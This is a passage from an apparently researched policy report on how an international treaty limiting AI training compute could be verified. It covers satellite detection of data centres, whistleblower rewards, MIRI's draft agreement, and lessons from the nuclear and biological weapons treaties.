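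Programs that classify a data centre's work from such signals have done well when the owner cooperates. A treaty would have to deal with owners who try to disguise training as something else, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has systematically tested the programs against them. Harack and colleagues judge that countries couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

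A treaty signed sooner would have to rely on giving inspectors extensive access and switching off any chips whose work they couldn't check. Scher and Thiergart point out that such access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. However, foreign officials would spend long periods inside a country's most valuable data centres.

### Finding secret sites

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest site that can be found this way uses about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size has rows of cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building. At a site with 1,000 chips, the equipment on the roof could belong to a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment.

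Their 10-megawatt limit rests on one public study, in which a program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But the study didn't include sites that anyone was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might manage to hide one with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

Electricity records have similar limits. Data centres draw steady power, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines, some of which use hundreds of megawatts. Even when officials know that a site is full of computers, they can't tell from its power use alone whether the computers are training AI or simulating the climate.

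How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its compute limit. On the assumptions about chip speed used earlier, these are the numbers of chips that could reach various proposed limits in a year:

| Proposal | Training banned above | Chips needed | How easy the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | About 80 | Fits in a container |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | About 800 | Looks like an ordinary commercial building |
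| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | About 80,000 | Visible from space and difficult to conceal |

A strict limit on the scale of training would keep the permitted models weaker, but inspectors would have to look for far smaller sites. A looser limit would be much easier to verify, but it would allow training at about the scale of today's leading models.

Whistleblowers may reveal violations that satellites miss. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since someone who exposed a government's secret project would be in much more danger than someone who exposed a bank.

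The more employees a project has, the more likely it is that one of them will report a violation. If each employee independently had a 0.3% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95% with 1,000 employees but only 6% with 20. Strong fear of the government could make employees much less likely to report, and a project might need only 20 people if AI did most of the research.

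### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft shows what a strict treaty would involve. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. Its main limits, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
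| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only at a monitored site |

Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might have. The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would rule out any new model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, let alone a frontier model. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis and driving.

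Under the draft, an international technical body would track chips, monitor approved training and update the limits. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored training run, and the body could pause a run if it found the results alarming. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips, training spread across many sites, and methods that would make general models much more capable.

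A country accused of a violation would have five days to respond. If the United States and China confirmed the violation, they could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would permit cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility developing superintelligence. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly, limit the damage and end the attack once the facility stopped that work.

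The military clause is the most alarming part. MIRI argues that governments already attack what they see as serious threats, so it is better to set rules for when they may. The argument is reasonable for a small country with one illegal data centre, but much less convincing if the suspect is China or the United States, since a strike could start a nuclear war. Intelligence can also be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that Iraq had already abandoned.

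Under the voting rules, the United States or China could also block a short-notice inspection of itself, unless an accused country had to abstain. The executive council would have to approve these inspections unanimously, and at first those two countries would be its only members. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours. No member has ever requested such an inspection, though.

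MIRI wants to restrict research because training keeps getting more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, a 16-chip limit would have to drop to less than one chip after three years to have the same effect. Governments would then need to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI calls undesirable even if it were possible. A fair objection is that a state with the power to forbid ideas might abuse it. MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and it hopes to keep the forbidden areas narrow.

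MIRI gives a similar answer to people who fear that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. It accepts that the draft would create some of that risk, but says that without the draft, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That comparison supports the draft only if someone is likely to build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which MIRI doubts. MIRI's main justification for the draft is the risk of human extinction, and readers who think that risk is very small will find the draft's drawbacks hard to accept.

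Others ask why governments shouldn't wait for clearer evidence of danger. MIRI replies that nobody can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and that once a dangerous model existed, a treaty would have to control everyone who ran it as well as anyone who trained another. Waiting would also let more chips spread. This is a good argument for starting to register chips now, which costs little and leaves the decision about a ban open. It is a weaker argument for an immediate halt lasting decades.

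MIRI admits that no government is ready to sign. It suggests that governments start with smaller steps, such as counting their domestic chips, opening secure channels between officials and notifying each other about large training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on resembles the second of these. Notifying each other about training runs would reveal much more about their intentions, because each government would have to disclose something it now keeps secret.

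### Why abilities are harder to check than hardware

All these methods work best on physical things. A country could surrender one copy of a forbidden model and secretly keep another. Inspectors could not detect the hidden copy unless someone ran it on chips they were watching.

Algorithms are even harder to find, since a better training method may be a few pages of code or an idea in someone's head. Developing one can also take little hardware. Scher cites an analysis which found that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a much bigger and more visible test.

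Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including interviews with scientists, searches under international warrants and AI programs that review a company's code. He would also place full-time auditors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at power stations since 1978. These measures depend heavily on knowing whom to watch. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to monitor. Monitoring them would seriously intrude on their lives, however.

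Automating AI research would make it less effective to monitor human researchers. An AI system that designs training methods writes code, runs programs and reads the results, much like one that builds shopping websites. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to read what the system was writing, which would expose customers' private work. AI systems that do research are also easy to copy, and they don't have to be hired, flown to a laboratory or persuaded to keep quiet. However, monitoring them raises fewer objections than monitoring people, so a treaty could require developers to log everything these systems do on declared chips.

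Inspectors could verify a limit on ability by testing models directly, but a government could give them a weaker model than the one it used. Digital fingerprints could show that the two were the same, but not that the inspectors had drawn out the model's full ability. Each side would also want to keep its best tests for hacking or weapons knowledge secret from the other. A treaty could more easily ban training above a compute limit and use tests to look for warning signs. If a model trained within the limit was much better than expected, inspectors would have a reason to search for secret research.

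### Nuclear and biological precedents

Baker and colleagues propose AI inspections that would work much like nuclear ones. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency measures it, seals containers and installs cameras. This works well for declared sites. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while the agency was checking the country's declared material. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work, including the right to test dust and soil for traces of nuclear material. Inspectors could not find secret AI training this way, because it leaves no such traces.

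North Korea's case shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992 the agency's measurements showed that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, but other governments couldn't agree on a response that worked. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. MIRI's draft would require a country to give a year's notice before withdrawing and let the other members use that time to remove its ability to build superintelligence. To do that, they would need either the country's cooperation or the willingness to use force.

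The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme even though it was one of the three governments that looked after the treaty. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but clearly they could not each be assumed to speak up independently. Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

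Countries later spent years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Governments could raise both objections to AI inspections. Small laboratories can grow dangerous microbes with the same equipment they use to make vaccines, just as a few chips can run either permitted or forbidden AI research.

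Large-scale training is closer to the nuclear case, because it needs scarce equipment from a handful of factories. Inspectors could therefore check compliance with a treaty limiting it by counting that equipment. How long this worked would depend on how quickly researchers learned to do the same training with fewer chips.
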